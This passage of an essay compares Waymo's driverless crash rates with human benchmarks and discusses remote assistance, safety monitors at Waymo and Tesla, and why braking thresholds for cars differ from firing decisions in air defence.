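Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The most useful peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo. It covers driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage comes from Waymo.

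For the human baseline, Kusano and colleagues used crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities and on the same types of road, leaving out motorways. They also adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per mile, compared with the human baseline |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death, all crashes | 85% lower |
| Any injury, collisions between vehicles at junctions | 96% lower |
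| Any injury, crashes with pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Any injury, crashes with cyclists | 82% lower |
| Any injury, crashes with motorcyclists | 82% lower |

Chance cannot explain the larger differences. For injury crashes at junctions, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common in Waymo's cars.

This baseline avoids one objection to Tesla's figures, because a robotaxi cannot hand the difficult miles to a human driver and drop them from its record. But Waymo decides where to operate and can suspend service in bad weather. Its human comparison group also includes drunk drivers and, like Tesla's national average, old cars. A 2024 study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers. It had 90%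 fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the gap.

Deaths are too rare to compare. At the US average that Norman used, about one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The figures also exclude motorways, where most Level 2 driving takes place and where Waymo began carrying the public without a driver only in November 2025.

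Even with those limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on city streets is far stronger than any such evidence for Level 2 cars. It does not show that a Level 2 car would be safe without a driver. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as radar, cameras and detailed maps, and Waymo tested them for years with people at the wheel before running them without drivers.

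### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars have no supervisor on board. When a car cannot interpret something, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says the car stays in control throughout and may reject the suggestion.

In this arrangement, the remote worker responds when a car sends a request for help, rather than watching it drive and waiting for it to fail. The car has usually slowed or stopped by then, so the worker needs neither vigilance nor fast reactions. But the car sends no request if its software doesn't detect that it has made an error. Remote staff are therefore very unlikely to explain Waymo's low rate of sudden collisions, though they may prevent some crashes by directing cars away from confusing places. Waymo's crash figures include any effect of this help, good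 or bad, so they measure the performance of cars that occasionally get human advice.

The advice can also cause harm. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and an approaching moped rider braked and fell. In the earlier model, this counts as part of *g*, the harm people do by intervening.

Depending on remote help can also leave cars stuck when many need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some stood still at junctions and blocked traffic. At Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, remote workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to a New York Times report of November 2023. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars received such help only 2% to 4% of the time.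 Both services could be called driverless, yet they may have needed very different amounts of human attention, for which no standard measure exists.

### Robotaxis with safety monitors

Unlike Level 2 carmakers, Waymo has published an estimate of how often supervisors prevented a collision, based on its earlier testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car and the other road users would have done if the operator had not.

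The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not intervened. On these figures, the operators prevented 62% of the 47 contacts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 74%. The supervised cars had about 3 contacts per million miles and would have had about 8 without the operators.

This is some of the best evidence that supervision can make a machine safer, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they depend on guesses about how other drivers would have behaved. Most of the contacts were minor. In nearly all of them, someone else had broken a rule or made a mistake. An operator can do little about a car that hits theirs from behind, so 62% may understate how well operators handled the errors they could correct. The operators were also trained employees, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a customer would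 supervise the system after using it for a year.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In the San Francisco area, it kept an employee in the driver's seat. In January 2026, it began offering some rides in Austin with no supervisor on board.

By the middle of that month, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA. It had not published the corresponding mileage, but the press estimated it at about 800,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's financial results. That would be one crash every 57,000 miles, with a confidence interval of about 34,000 to 105,000 miles that accounts only for chance.

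Critics have compared this rate with much lower rates for human drivers, which is unfair because companies must report even minor bumps by driverless systems, while ordinary drivers often don't report them. Comparing it with the Waymo figures in the table would be just as misleading, since those count injuries. Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders could not tell who was at fault or whether the monitor tried to intervene. It did not publish how often monitors stopped a car in time. The early data therefore cannot show whether Tesla's monitors made its taxis safer, or whether the taxis were ready to run without them.

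California requires companies that test with a safety driver to report each time the driver takes over for safety reasons. These counts are a poor measure of how often drivers prevent crashes, because companies interpret the requirement differently and cautious drivers often take over when nothing would have happened. Waymo used simulations to try to distinguish the takeovers that prevented a crash from those that didn't.

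### From cars to weapons

Waymo's record does not support removing the human from air defence as well, mainly because a car, unlike an air defence system, can usually slow down when its software is uncertain.

Stopping can sometimes cause harm. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. But stopping early nearly always does far less harm than hitting someone, whereas people can die whether an air-defence system fires or holds fire.

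Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the expected deaths from ignoring a real danger, and *F* the expected deaths from acting on a false one. Acting causes fewer deaths on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

| Decision | Deaths if a real danger is ignored (*M*) | Deaths if a false one is acted on (*F*) | Act if *p* exceeds |
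|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a possible pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| Ship fires at a track that may be a two-seat jet | 30 | 2 | 6% |
| Ship fires at a track that may be an airliner | 30 | 290 | 91% |

All the inputs are invented, and the rows for the ship assume that its missile never misses and that it has no other defence. Even so, the car should brake on the slightest suspicion, while the right threshold for the ship ranges from 6% to 91%, depending on what the aircraft would be if it weren't an enemy. Rogers did not know that he was choosing between a fighter and an airliner, so he could not have known which threshold applied. Changing the threshold, as the Air Force in effect did when it took over Patriot's authority to fire, reduces deaths from one kind of error but increases deaths from the other, and only better identification reduces both kinds of error.

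Waymo's method of establishing its safety record does not work for weapons either. Waymo could drive tens of millions of miles and count the crashes, but Patriot crews have had too few engagements to measure safety that way. An army can test a weapon in exercises, but an enemy will try to behave in ways the exercises did not include. Cars have to deal with other road users' mistakes, but very few road users try to disguise what they are.

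The evidence about people who watch automation does carry over. It is a reason not to rely on a last-second human veto, but it doesn't show that the computer should fire on its own.

Some weapons are closer to the car's position. A gun that defends a ship against missiles in the last mile or so can fire automatically at small, fast objects heading straight for the hull, because few friendly aircraft should ever be there and waiting is almost certainly fatal. *F* is small and *M* is large, much as they are for braking. By contrast, the jets that the Gettysburg fired on were flying towards an American carrier at night, during a missile attack, because they were returning to land on it.
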